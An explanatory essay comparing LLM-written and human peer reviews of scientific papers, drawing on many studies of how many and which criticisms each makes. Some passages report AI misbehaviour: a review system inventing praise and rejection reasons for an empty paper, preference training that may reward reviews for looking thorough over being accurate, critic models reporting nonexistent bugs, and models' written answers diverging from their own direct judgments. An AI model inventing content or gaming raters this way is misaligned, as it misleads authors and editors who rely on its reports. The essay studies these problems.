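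The economist Joshua Gans guesses that AI wrote about half of the many referee reports he received in one year. He says he can recognize them by their pedantic comments about formatting and their requests for "empirical confirmation" of purely theoretical papers. Some also complain that formal proofs are missing, then comment in detail on those proofs, which are in the appendix.

This is anecdotal evidence from a small number of reviews, and the way Gans identifies AI reviews is partly circular. If pedantry is the sign of an AI review, the reviews he identifies will be pedantic by definition, and he will misclassify any pedantic human reviews as AI. In one case he did use detection software, which flagged three of the five reports on a paper, one of them only in part. The report he had suspected from the start was also the most favourable of the five, so a harsh verdict isn't necessarily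 what annoys authors about these reviews.

### What models criticize less

A reviewer who judges importance poorly should also neglect some things that matter, and novelty is the clearest case. In *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025) had eight models review 676 rejected ICLR papers from 2021 to 2024. They labelled each strength and weakness by the part of the paper it concerned and the quality it addressed, such as validity, novelty or clarity. They then compared these labels with the labels for the points that area chairs stressed in their final summaries.

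All eight models often praised novelty but rarely criticized it. The researchers scored the overlap from 0 to 1, using a measure that combines precision and recall. DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini each scored 0.95 for weaknesses of validity and 0.12 for weaknesses of novelty, while Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.95 and 0.01.

These models are older, and the comparison is demanding because an area chair's summary of a rejected paper concentrates on the reasons for rejection, which often include a lack of novelty. But Teo and colleagues found the same tendency in newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro. Human reviewers criticized novelty more heavily than the Gemini models, which concentrated on methods. Human reviewers also criticize framing more than models do. In the page-by-page counts by Ghosh and colleagues, human criticism is heaviest on the first five pages, where authors explain their problem and why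 it matters. Models almost never criticize the opening pages. Their criticism is heavier on the sixth and seventh pages, which mostly contain results, and it continues past page 30.

Either poor judgment of importance or a lack of knowledge would explain this. A reviewer has to know the earlier work to say that an idea is old, whereas checking a results table against an appendix requires only the PDF. Shin and colleagues gave the models only the paper, and Ghosh and colleagues turned off web search.

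Models also devote a smaller share of their criticism to writing than people do, which this view does not easily explain. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compares how often models and human reviewers complain about each of 19 subjects. For every model, writing quality made up a smaller share of the weaknesses listed than it did for humans. The gap ranged from 5.3 percentage points (Gemini 3 Flash) to 11.8 (GPT-5.4 mini and a large Qwen3 model). Complaints about wording and layout are often the most minor ones in a review, so if models criticized more because they included minor faults, they should make more of these complaints than people do. Their extra criticism is mostly technical, and it is harder to tell whether a technical point is minor.

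### Counting major and minor flaws separately

If the surplus were mostly trivia, models should beat human referees at finding minor flaws but not at finding major ones. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, provide a way to check. They collected the flaws that any human or AI reviewer had raised in 600 machine-learning papers. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, checked each flaw against the paper and labelled the valid ones critical (a methodological error or a faulty proof, for instance) or minor (such as a typo or formatting problem). The researchers then calculated each reviewer's recall for both kinds:

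| Reviewer | Critical flaws found | Minor flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 31.1% | 25.3% |
| Reviewer2 | 64.4% | 47.0% |
| DeepReview | 34.9% | 23.1% |
| TreeReview | 24.5% | 31.6% |
| CycleReviewer | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| SEA | 19.7% | 20.8% |

The five systems below the human row are purpose-built LLM reviewers. Only TreeReview fits the prediction, finding more minor flaws and fewer critical ones than human reviewers do. It also spends about a quarter of its effort on formatting and clarity. Reviewer2, the most thorough of the five, finds about twice as many critical flaws as a human review and 1.9 times as many minor ones, so the extra flaws it finds are not disproportionately minor.

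Phan and colleagues also tested whether reviewers put critical flaws first. They gave each valid flaw 2 points if critical and 1 if minor, and divided the points by log₂(position + 1) so that later flaws count for less. They then divided the total by the highest total the same flaws could earn in any order. Humans and all five systems scored about 0.97 out of 1, but even bad orderings score high on this scale. With two critical and two minor flaws, the worst possible order scores 0.83. The result suggests that LLM reviewers usually put the bigger problems first, but it can't show small differences in judgment.

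The main weakness of this evidence is that a language model assigned the severity labels, and whether language models can judge severity is the question in dispute. When experienced researchers labelled some of the same flaws, their agreement with the model was weak, at 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two categories are also coarse. A request for more repeated runs concerns methodology, so a model may well call it critical when a specialist would consider it minor.

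### Whether an appendix error matters

One reply to the complaint about appendices is that authors are responsible for every page they submit. Ghosh and colleagues accept this, saying that an error in a table in Appendix G is still an error and that a reviewer who finds it improves the paper. Appendices also often contain important material. If the proof of a paper's main theorem is there and has a mistake, the theorem may be false. The mismatch between *T* and 1.0 might be a slip in the write-up, or it might mean that the authors trained their system on something other than the objective they derived, and we can't tell which from the page it appears on.

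This shows that criticism of an appendix is not always minor. But a review should still make clear which of its points could change the paper's conclusions. An author can correct a mislabelled table in a minute, but an editor may mistake it for a reason to reject the paper if the review lists it among the main weaknesses. Ghosh and colleagues say that their recent submissions received reviews of this kind, with most of the main concerns coming from deep in the appendix. But they didn't measure how often models describe such points as serious.

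### How to test the view

A proper test would compare how severe a reviewer says a fault is with how severe it really is. Researchers often know only what the reviewer says. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (2026), for example, infers severity from a review's headings, the strength of its language and its scores. Severity also can't be judged from the subject of a complaint alone. In that study's examples, a missing comparison counts as major when it leaves the central claim untested, but as minor when the missing work appeared at about the same time as the paper under review.

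To measure real severity, researchers could collect model reviews and unaided human reviews of the same papers, split them into items and reword all the items in one style. Specialists in each subfield would then rate the items without knowing who wrote them. Each item would need several raters, because two experts in the study by Kim and colleagues gave the same significance rating only 59.9% of the time. If this view is correct, the models' extra items should be rated clearly lower than the human items, and the severity that models state should be only weakly related to the ratings. If the extra items are rated about as high as the human ones, poor judgment can't be the main reason models produce them.

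In a more controlled version, experimenters could plant the same error in the main body of one copy of a paper and in the appendix of another, and separately vary whether it affects the main result or only a side experiment. A reviewer with good judgment would call the error more serious when it affects the main result, wherever it appears.

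## The view that people leave out faults that models report

The extra criticisms may instead be valid ones that human referees leave out. A referee has a deadline, limited time and usually no pay, while AAAI's system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day for under a dollar each. A model can check every table against the text because doing so costs almost nothing. Even a model that judged the importance of each fault perfectly could therefore write a longer review than a person does.

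People can leave a fault out because they never notice it or because they decide it isn't worth mentioning. The model's extra criticism helps authors in the first case, but in the second it is trivial if they were right to omit it. Ratings of individual criticisms help to distinguish the two cases, because specialists should give low ratings to points that a good referee would drop.

### How specialists rated individual criticisms

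The most detailed ratings come from Kim and colleagues. They chose 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. Each had public referee reports and its original manuscript on the preprint site Research Square, so the models could review the version the referees had seen. The forty-five scientists rated 2,960 items from up to three human reviews and three AI reviews per paper. They also picked the best and worst human review of each paper, which gives the study two human baselines.

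| Reviewer | Correct | Significance of correct items, 0 to 2 | Enough evidence | Good on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

An item is good on the combined measure if it is correct, has the highest level of significance and comes with enough evidence. The models were wrong more often than the top-rated human reviewer. About 14% of GPT-5.2's items were judged incorrect, compared with 8% of the human's. But the models' correct items tended to be more significant. GPT-5.2 clearly beat the top-rated human on the combined measure, while the other two models' leads were small enough to be chance. All three models did much better than the lowest-rated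 human.

The scientists were less impressed when they judged each review as a whole. They thought GPT-5.2's review matched or beat the best human review on 48.6% of papers, but the other two models' reviews did so on only about 30%.

Some of the models' advantage may come from their instructions. The researchers told the models to support each criticism with quotations from the paper, its code or outside sources. The human referees had no such instruction, so the models' higher marks for evidence are not surprising. The ratings are also uncertain. Two scientists rating the same item disagreed about its correctness 14% of the time, which is more than the six-point gap between GPT-5.2 and the top-rated human. Random disagreement mostly averages out over hundreds of items, but a shared bias would not, and the scientists could have shared one because they knew which reviews came from models.

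### Criticisms that no human raised

These averages include many points that both models and people made. To find the ones that only models made, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare items from different reviewers of the same paper, 65,704 pairs in all. Two items matched if they contained the same complaint about the same part of the paper. Of the models' items, 26% had no match in any human review.

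| Models' items | No human raised it | A human also raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81.8% | 84.4% |
| Highly significant, if correct | 57.6% | 63.5% |
| Enough evidence, if correct and at least marginally significant | 93.5% | 93.2% |
| Good on all three | 48.1% | 54.8% |

This is the best evidence that people leave out valid criticism. The specialists rated 48.1% of the points that referees had omitted as good on all three counts, almost the same as for the best human reviewers' own items (48.2%). If referees had omitted these points because they were worthless, the specialists should have rated them far lower than the rest. The omitted points were less often highly significant, but only by six percentage points, which suggests that people filter by importance to some extent.

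The true difference could be larger, because GPT-5.4 sometimes matched items that didn't belong together. In a test on hand-labelled pairs, it recognized 96.8% of the pairs that were different. That sounds accurate, but a paper with three human reviews of average length has about 26 human items, and each model item needs comparing with all of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that a new item gets at least one false match is

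1 − 0.968²⁶ ≈ 0.57

The researchers adjusted for such errors, and their estimate of the share of new items ranges from 16% to 35%. But adjusting the total doesn't identify which items are in the wrong group. Some items in the right-hand column are probably new, which would make the two columns look more alike than they should.

Human referees also leave out most of what their colleagues report. Only 25.8% of one referee's items appeared in another referee's review of the same paper, close to the 27% that Fichtl and colleagues found at ICLR. A single model covered 27.1% of a referee's items. Much of what a model adds is therefore the sort of thing another human referee would add. Models also leave out important points. The three models together missed about two-fifths of the human items that were good on all three counts.

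The scientists' written comments suggest that people may miss faults because the checks needed to find them are mostly laborious. Of 132 comments on the models' strengths, 45 praised their scrutiny of statistics and methods, 28 their inspection of source code, 27 their technical depth in the field, and 15 their ability to spot contradictions between sections.

For example, one paper used neural networks to calculate how electrons behave in solids. Its main text described a formula with separate parts for electrons of opposite spin, but its algorithm seemed to multiply two identical parts. GPT-5.2 opened the code, found that it allowed more than one version of the calculation, and pointed out that readers couldn't tell which one the paper had used. No other reviewer raised this. The expert was impressed that GPT-5.2 had looked at the code, and admitted, "I am not doing it on a regular basis",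 because it takes so much time. If referees leave out such a fault because they never opened the code, they haven't judged it unimportant.

### What the limit of five items hides

Because of the limit of five, the models listed only 4.2 criticisms per review on average. If 26% of these were new, each model review contributed about one point that no human had made, and about half of those points were good on all three criteria. In the counts by Żurawicki and colleagues, GPT-5 had no such limit and listed 4.6 more weaknesses than a human referee. The ratings therefore cover only the criticisms that a model lists when limited to five, and most of the surplus probably consists of criticisms that it would leave out under that limit.

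The limit also helps the models' percentages, because human referees could include minor points without having to choose their best five. A rough count from the study's totals shows how much this matters. The scientists made 109 assessments of papers, since 27 papers had two raters. Dividing the rated items by 109 gives:

| Per review | Items | Good on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 10.4 | 5.0 |
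| GPT-5.2 | 4.1 | 2.4 |

The best human review thus made about twice as many good criticisms as GPT-5.2's, though they were a smaller share of its total. The human referee's five best points might well have been better than GPT-5.2's five best.

Kim and colleagues also provide some evidence on longer lists, though here a language model did the rating. They built a benchmark of 78 papers in which the model applies the scientists' three criteria, and used it to compare several systems:

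| System | Limit | Items per review | Good on all three | Good human items also found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own, with GPT-5.4 | 5 | 3.60 | 93.8% | 26.6% |
| Their own, with GPT-5.4 | 15 | 7.35 | 95.5% | 42.3% |
| Their own, with Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 4.73 | 71.5% | 39.0% |
| OpenAIReview, with Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 18.64 | 57.6% | 41.0% |

With GPT-5.4, raising the limit doubled the number of criticisms without lowering their quality. Of the two systems using Claude Opus 4.7, the one without a limit produced lower-quality criticisms on average but more good ones, about 10.7 per paper (18.64 × 0.576) compared with about 3.4 (4.73 × 0.715). About seven of its 14 extra criticisms were therefore good. The extra criticisms hardly increased the share of good human criticisms found, so most of them were probably ones that the human referees hadn't made.

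If about half of the extra items in a long list are good, both explanations are partly right, because people leave out useful criticism and models add a lot that isn't useful. But half is probably an overestimate, since the model doing the rating passed 88.9% of GPT-5.2's items, whereas the scientists passed only 60.0%. The two Claude systems also differ in more than their limits, so the way OpenAIReview works may explain part of the drop in quality.

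### What authors and referees say about AI reviews

Biswas and colleagues surveyed authors and committee members at AAAI's 2026 conference, where the AI reviews had no such limit, and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated statements about AI and human reviews from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

Respondents scored the AI reviews higher for identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points), raising points that the respondents hadn't considered (0.61) and overall thoroughness (0.48). They scored the AI reviews worse for overemphasizing minor issues (by 0.38) and for making technical errors of their own (0.22).

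Committee members also answered questions about what each kind of reviewer misses. Of these respondents, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns that a human would have struggled to catch, and 21.3% disagreed. 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. Only 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper, though a referee may learn about a real fault and still think that the paper deserves the same verdict.

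When asked whether the AI review had raised important points that the human reviews left out, 34.4% of authors agreed and 37.6% disagreed.

A smaller survey got a much more positive answer. *To Trust or Not to Trust* (Leblanc and Picek, 2026) questioned 56 authors at two computer-science venues where GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 had written an extra review of each paper. Of these authors, 80.4% said that the AI review had identified issues the human reviewers hadn't mentioned. This survey asked about any issues, whereas AAAI had asked about important ones, which probably explains much of the difference. About as many authors, 82%, said that the human reviewers had identified issues the AI had missed.

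In the smaller survey, 82.1% of authors also used at least some of the AI feedback when they prepared the final version of their papers. This is better evidence than a favourable opinion because revising takes work, although correcting a single sentence would count. More than half still trusted the AI review less than the human ones, and some complained that it exaggerated the seriousness of real limitations.

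Neither survey was blind, and people chose whether to respond. At AAAI, only 575 responses about AI reviews came from authors, covering at most 2.5% of the papers reviewed. The average ratings are also hard to compare because authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. Authors may rate human reviews harshly because those reviews include scores that can get a paper rejected, while the AI reviews included no scores. The differences were larger among authors than among committee members, so the overall figures depend partly on who answered.

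### A comparison with paid reviewers

If people omit faults because they are rushed and unpaid, better working conditions should narrow the gap. King and Worthington used reviews written under unusually good conditions at rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives researchers feedback before they submit a paper to a journal. RapidPeer pays its reviewers well, tells them to read the entire paper and be comprehensive, and asks for at least one and a half to two pages. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

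The study covered 124 submissions and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each submission twice, with and without the purpose-built prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, acting as judge, first decided which topics were relevant to each paper, so that a paper without figures would not lose marks for them, and then compared the human and AI reviews on those topics. Former editors of major journals also compared a sample of the reviews, without knowing which ones a model had written.

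The AI reviews did better than the human reviews on every criterion, by wide margins. They made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources. The human reviewers were paid and had clear instructions but still did worse, so haste can't be the whole reason for their omissions. Even a careful reader may be unable to check everything in a long paper within a reasonable time. But the study had no unpaid reviewers for comparison, so it's unclear whether better conditions narrowed the gap.

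One objection is that a language model, GPT-5.5, judged most of the comparisons. It comes from a different company than Claude, and King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to check whether the judge was responding to style alone. But the two models may still have similar ideas about what makes a criticism good. The editors provide a partial check, though Li objects that they can't properly assess a review's scientific depth without reading the paper as closely as its authors or referees do.

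A review that deliberately left out minor points would also be at a disadvantage in this comparison, because reviewers were told to be comprehensive and the judge went through a list of relevant topics. A win for the longer review therefore doesn't show that each of its extra points was worth making.

The low error rate seems to conflict with the specialists' ratings of reviews of Nature-family papers, in which models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than any model in that study and may make fewer mistakes. The two studies also checked reviews differently. King and Worthington checked the claims in each review against the manuscript, while Kim and colleagues relied on specialists who could also recognize a misunderstanding of the field.

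### Journal studies that disagree

Some studies at journals favour models and others favour human reviewers. Of those that favour models, *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) has the best blinding. It used 40 manuscripts submitted to a cardiology journal, half of which were eventually accepted, and compared 77 human reviews with 41 by Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. Two investigators rewrote all the reviews in a common format, removing bullet points and other signs of AI authorship. Two editors then scored the reviews without knowing their source.

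The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14, and the human ones 11.4. The AI reviews scored higher on focus, balance, suggestions, precision and the clarity of their recommendation. They averaged 1.93 out of 2 on focus, which measured whether the comments dealt with the manuscript's core content, and the human ones averaged 1.68. We would not expect this if the models had mostly added trivia. But the editors scored whole reviews on a three-point scale, and a review could get full marks for focus despite several trivial comments. Removing the bullet points may also have made long lists less irritating.

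Early results from the BMJ also suggest this. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues had an editor rate 25 AI reviews and 10 human reviews of five submissions. The AI reviews averaged 4.12 out of 5 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, and the human reviews averaged 2.70. Five submissions and one editor are too few to settle much, and the researchers plan to cover 200 submissions.

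There is also evidence against this view. In a study published in the *Postgraduate Medical Journal*, Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok compared human and ChatGPT reviews of 119 *BMJ Open* articles. According to King and Worthington's summary, the human reports raised more detailed and more varied substantive points. Rajakumar and colleagues conclude that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgment and awareness of context. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, a study of ophthalmology journals, similarly found that comments from ChatGPT 4o and Gemini needed more detail and better support from the literature. The ophthalmology study used older models, from the generation whose weaknesses sections contained less technical content than human ones at ICLR and NeurIPS, so its findings may have little bearing on the long reviews that newer models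 write.

*How do authors want to use AI for review?* (Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi, *EMBO Reports*, 2026) describes a survey in which authors also preferred human reviews. The researchers gave biologists an AI review of a manuscript that human referees had already reviewed through Review Commons, a service that reviews preprints independently of any journal. The AI review came from qed, a commercial tool that breaks a paper into its main claims and lists gaps in the support for each one. Of the biologists, 109 rated both kinds of feedback from 0 to 5 on seven qualities. The human reviews scored higher on five, including detail, insight and identifying the most relevant gaps, and about the same on clarity and politeness.

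This comparison put the AI at a disadvantage because it set one AI review against the combined reports of typically three referees, and three people will usually cover more than one reviewer, human or not. The authors also knew which review came from the AI. However, two of the three researchers founded the company behind qed, so they had no obvious interest in a result that favoured humans.

Li concludes from this literature that authors and reviewers generally do not rate AI reviews as better than human ones. That fits the EMBO survey but not AAAI's, where respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria. The journal studies differ in their models, fields and judges. They also compare whole reviews, so none can show whether a criticism that only the model makes identifies a real fault that the referees missed or something they were right to ignore.

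### Faulty sentences in older reviews

An earlier study, *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024), found that a smaller share of sentences was faulty in human reviews than in AI reviews. Forty researchers in language technology read reviews of ICLR and NeurIPS papers and labelled a sentence "deficient" if it was factually wrong, unconstructive, unsupported or overly subjective. They labelled 13.97% of the sentences by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude Opus as deficient, compared with 6.27% of those by humans. All 60 AI reviews contained at least one deficient sentence, as did 72% of the 380 human reviews.

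The kinds of error are more informative than the totals. Requests for work outside the paper's scope made up 30.5% of the models' deficient sentences but only 4.4% of the human ones. People more often complained about the absence of something that the paper already contained. Such neglect accounted for 19.6% of their deficient sentences and 5.8% of the models'. Multiplying by the overall rates gives the share of all sentences in the reviews:

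| Share of all sentences | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the paper's scope | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Neglects what the paper states | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Even in 2024, then, models were somewhat less likely than people to overlook something in a paper, although they asked for too much. Du and colleagues attribute the human errors partly to impatience, which fits the idea that busy referees miss things. But different people labelled the human and AI reviews, and one group may have been stricter. The models are also several generations old, so the totals are mainly of historical interest.

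### What would settle the matter

Specialists could settle this question with the same blind rating that would show whether models misjudge severity, provided that they rated every item in uncapped reviews. Rating only the most prominent criticisms wouldn't be enough, because the dispute is about the rest of the list. The researchers would also need to record the order of the items in each review. If the quality of the criticisms that only models make falls sharply after the first few, most of the extra criticisms are padding. If they stay about as correct and significant as human ones all the way down the list, most of them are faults that people leave out.

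The researchers should also show the human referees the faults that the specialists confirmed and ask whether they had noticed them. Referees who never looked in the right place need more time or help with checking. If others saw a fault and chose not to mention it, they can explain why, and the specialists' ratings would show how often they were right to leave it out.

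## The view that prompts and training produce the extra criticism

A model may also list many weaknesses because its prompt asks for them and its training rewarded answers that looked thorough. If this is the main reason, it should list far fewer with a different prompt or different training. It should also withdraw some of its criticisms when asked about them one at a time.

### What a review form invites

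Almost every review prompt includes a place to list weaknesses. The training prompt in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), for example, requires a weaknesses section in every review, however good the paper is. Some prompts are worded as if the paper must have weaknesses. *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (2025), a benchmark, instructs the model in one prompt to "generate major limitations" in one aspect of a paper, such as its literature review. A model that follows this instruction can't answer that the literature review is fine.

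Human referees fill in similar forms, and ICLR's guide also tells them to be as comprehensive as possible, but they can save time by stopping once they have found two good reasons to reject a paper. Stopping early saves a model almost nothing, and an empty field looks like a failure to do the task.

A prompt that asks for reasons to reject a paper can lead a model to invent them. In *Are We There Yet?*, Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave an empty document to three review systems, all running on GPT-4o. One system's prompt asked for potential reasons to accept and to reject the paper. This system wrote a full review that praised the "novel methodology" and the clear writing, then gave four reasons for rejection with two complaints under each. One complaint was that the paper might lack comparisons with the best existing methods. The other two systems reported that the paper had no content,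 and one of them listed this as the paper's only weakness.

The same model recognized an empty paper under other instructions, so the eight complaints must have come from the way the first system used it. The made-up praise also fits the finding that models list both more strengths and more weaknesses than human referees do. But this is a single demonstration with an older model, and it doesn't show how many unfounded complaints a form leads a model to make when it has a real paper to read.

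### What happens when the prompt changes

Żurawicki and colleagues made the broadest comparison of prompts. They had five models review the same 1,000 papers with a shorter and a more detailed prompt. The detailed prompt describes what belongs in each section and includes instructions to write a "thorough, fair, and constructive" review and to "be comprehensive but fair and open-minded" about weaknesses.

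| Model | Tokens per review, shorter prompt | Tokens per review, detailed prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,036 | 1,449 | +40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 470 | 637 | +36% |
| Gemma 3 | 679 | 898 | +32% |
| Qwen3.5 | 867 | 1,120 | +29% |
| OpenReviewer | 625 | 678 | +8% |

Human reviews of these papers average 532 tokens. GPT-5's reviews average 917 tokens more with the detailed prompt and 504 more with the shorter one. The choice between two reasonable prompts accounts for about 45% of the extra length, but even with the shorter prompt, GPT-5 writes almost twice as much as a human reviewer.

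This comparison can't show what would happen without a weaknesses field, because the shorter prompt also includes "Weaknesses" in a list of headings, even though the researchers meant it to leave the structure to the model. They counted individual criticisms only under the detailed prompt, so the extra text could contain more criticisms or the same ones at greater length.

The prompt had little effect on how often GPT-5 engaged with a paper's mathematics. It did so in 70% of its reviews under the shorter prompt and 76% under the detailed one, both far above the human rate. Gemma 3's rate rose more, from 17% to 33%.

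*Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) provides better evidence on the number of criticisms. A larger version of Gemma 3 reviewed 11,560 ICLR 2025 submissions with an ordinary review prompt. It also reviewed 600 of these papers with an "expert" prompt, which kept the same sections but put more emphasis on the importance of the research, whether the evidence supported the claims, and alternative explanations. A language model then labelled each weakness in several ways, including by argument depth, which runs from 1 for a bare assertion to 5 for a criticism that deals with counterarguments. A criticism that gives evidence scores at least 2, and one that explains why the evidence matters scores at least 3.

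The table's counts per review are the study's totals divided by the number of reviews. The last two columns cover only the 600 papers.

| Review | Weaknesses | Questions | Argument depth | Weaknesses about concepts, significance or limitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6.9 | 3.3 | 1.58 | 45% |
| Model, ordinary prompt | 13.5 | 10.0 | 1.77 | 38% |
| Model, expert prompt | 7.6 | 7.9 | 2.96 | 41% |

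With the expert prompt, the model listed 44% fewer weaknesses, close to the human number. This strongly supports the view that the prompt determines how many weaknesses a model lists, because the prompt seems to be the only important difference. Unlike the full set, the 600 papers include equal numbers of accepted, rejected and withdrawn submissions, but this can hardly explain such a large drop, because the smaller Gemma 3 lists only 4% more weaknesses for rejected papers than for accepted ones.

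However, the expert prompt mainly made each of the model's criticisms more elaborate, not more like a person's. This may have merged points that the ordinary reviews listed separately. The share of weaknesses about concepts, significance or limitations rose only slightly, and the model's questions became less useful for revision. Under the expert prompt, 31% of them pointed authors towards a concrete improvement, compared with 36% under the ordinary prompt and 44% of human referees' questions. Yang and colleagues warn that expert-sounding language can make criticism look more authoritative without improving the judgment behind it.

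The rise in argument depth is less certain than it looks because Gemma 3 labelled its own reviews. When people checked 150 of the labelled weaknesses, they agreed with the model only 65% of the time about whether a criticism contained reasoning. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.31, where 1 is perfect. The counts don't depend on these labels.

Prompts can't explain all of the extra criticism, because models differ even under identical instructions. With the same detailed prompt, GPT-5 lists more than twice as many weaknesses as DeepSeek-V3. Appendix-related criticism also grew sharply between GPT-5 and OpenAI's newer models with the prompt unchanged. The rest must come from the models' training or their greater ability to find faults.

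### Training on human reviews

*OpenReviewer* (Idahl and Ahmadi, 2024) offers the clearest test of whether training produces the extra criticism. Idahl and Ahmadi further trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, on 79,000 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS in which the reviewer had expressed fairly high confidence. They then had the resulting OpenReviewer model, the original Llama model and three larger models review 400 new papers with the same prompts, and converted all recommendations to a ten-point scale.

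| Reviewer | Average recommendation, 1 to 10 | Matches at least one human referee |
|---|---|---|
| Human referees | 5.4 | – |
| OpenReviewer | 5.4 | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before the extra training | 8.1 | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.9 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.6 | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | 7.7 | 23.8% |

OpenReviewer and the original Llama 3.1 8B are the same size and received the same prompts, so the extra training must have caused the drop from 8.1 to 5.4. Training can change how harsh a model's verdicts are, and here it made them harsher because the original model was far too generous.

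Idahl and Ahmadi didn't count criticisms, but Żurawicki and colleagues later did, and found that OpenReviewer typically lists as many weaknesses as a human reviewer. Its reviews are only 11% to 28% longer than human ones, depending on the prompt. It also responds less to prompts than the four general-purpose models do, as the first table shows. It seems to have learned from training on human reviews how much a referee normally writes, and asking for a comprehensive review hardly changes the length of its reviews.

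This is the best evidence that a model can review a paper without listing many weaknesses. But nobody counted the weaknesses that the original Llama model lists. It might have written short lists too, in which case the extra training changed its verdicts but not the number of its criticisms. A small model may also find fewer faults than GPT-5 does. And a human-length list isn't necessarily better, because a model that imitates referees will learn to leave out any valid criticisms they overlook.

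### How preference training could lengthen the list

General-purpose models learn from more than examples. In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and the model learns to produce the kind of answer that they prefer. This could favour long reviews in four steps:

1. The model writes two reviews of the same paper, one with five criticisms and one with twelve.
2. A rater chooses the better one. Checking twelve criticisms against a technical paper could take hours, so the rater checks a few and is impressed by the apparent thoroughness of the longer list.
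3. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict such choices. If raters usually prefer longer lists, it learns to give them higher scores.
4. The reviewing model then practises against the reward model, and any habit that raises its score becomes more common.

A simple calculation shows why doubtful criticisms could survive this process. Suppose an extra item earns *a* points for making the review look thorough and loses *b* points if the rater discovers that it is wrong. If *w* is the chance that the item is wrong and *c* the chance that the rater checks it, the expected gain is

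*a* − *w* × *c* × *b*

Suppose *a* is 1, *b* is 4, and the item is as likely to be wrong as right. If raters check a quarter of the items, adding this one gains 1 − 0.5 × 0.25 × 4 = 0.5 points on average. If they check every item, adding it loses one point on average. A correct but trivial item gains the full point, because raters who check it find no error. It would lose points only if raters also penalized triviality.

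Language models' general tendency to write long answers is well documented. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that longer answers accounted for much of the improvement from preference training on several sets of human and machine comparisons. A reward for length alone reproduced most of that improvement in its evaluations. The study did not examine paper reviews.

OpenAI found a related trade-off when it trained models to criticize other models' work. In *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticize summaries, and the criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used preference training to teach models to criticize computer code. People inserted bugs into the code, so raters knew at least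 one fault that a good critique should mention. These critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. When the researchers adjusted the system to write longer critiques, it caught more real bugs but also made more false or trivial complaints.

Developers of LLM reviewers now use similar methods. In *ActReview* (2026), the model writes eight responses to each prompt, which are scored against a fixed guide. Training then makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the longest of the eight tended to score best, the lists would gradually grow, although training also limits how far the model can drift from its starting point. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a reward based partly on how complete the review is and how closely its scores match human scores. Later training adds an LLM judge's assessment of the review's quality to that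 reward. *REM-CTX* (2026) describes comprehensiveness as a goal of earlier systems of this kind.

A reward for completeness may lead to long lists of weaknesses, depending on how it works. *ProReviewer* scores completeness by fixed rules. A rule that only checks whether each section is present would reward having a weaknesses section, but not having a long one. These are also specialized research systems. The training data and rewards behind GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models are not public, so preference training is a plausible but unproven explanation for their long lists.

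### When written answers go further than the model's own judgment

If training rewards answers for how they look, a model's written criticism could be harsher than its judgment. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, November 2026) found something similar in answers about earlier research. The study took 40 research questions from papers newly accepted at the COLM conference. These papers appeared after the models were trained and were excluded from the models' searches, so the questions should have looked open.

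Six models answered each question in two ways. In the ordinary version, a researcher planning a project asked whether anyone had already studied the question. In the direct version, the model had to answer yes or no, using the papers it had found for its ordinary answer.

| Model | Judged the question unstudied when asked directly | Said so plainly in an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% |
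| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% |

The ordinary answers rarely described the question as already studied. More often, they described it as open but mostly answered by related papers. The models made 43 claims that a paper came close to answering the question. An independent check found 34 of them wrong, and the models themselves rejected 31 of those 34 when they checked the papers separately.

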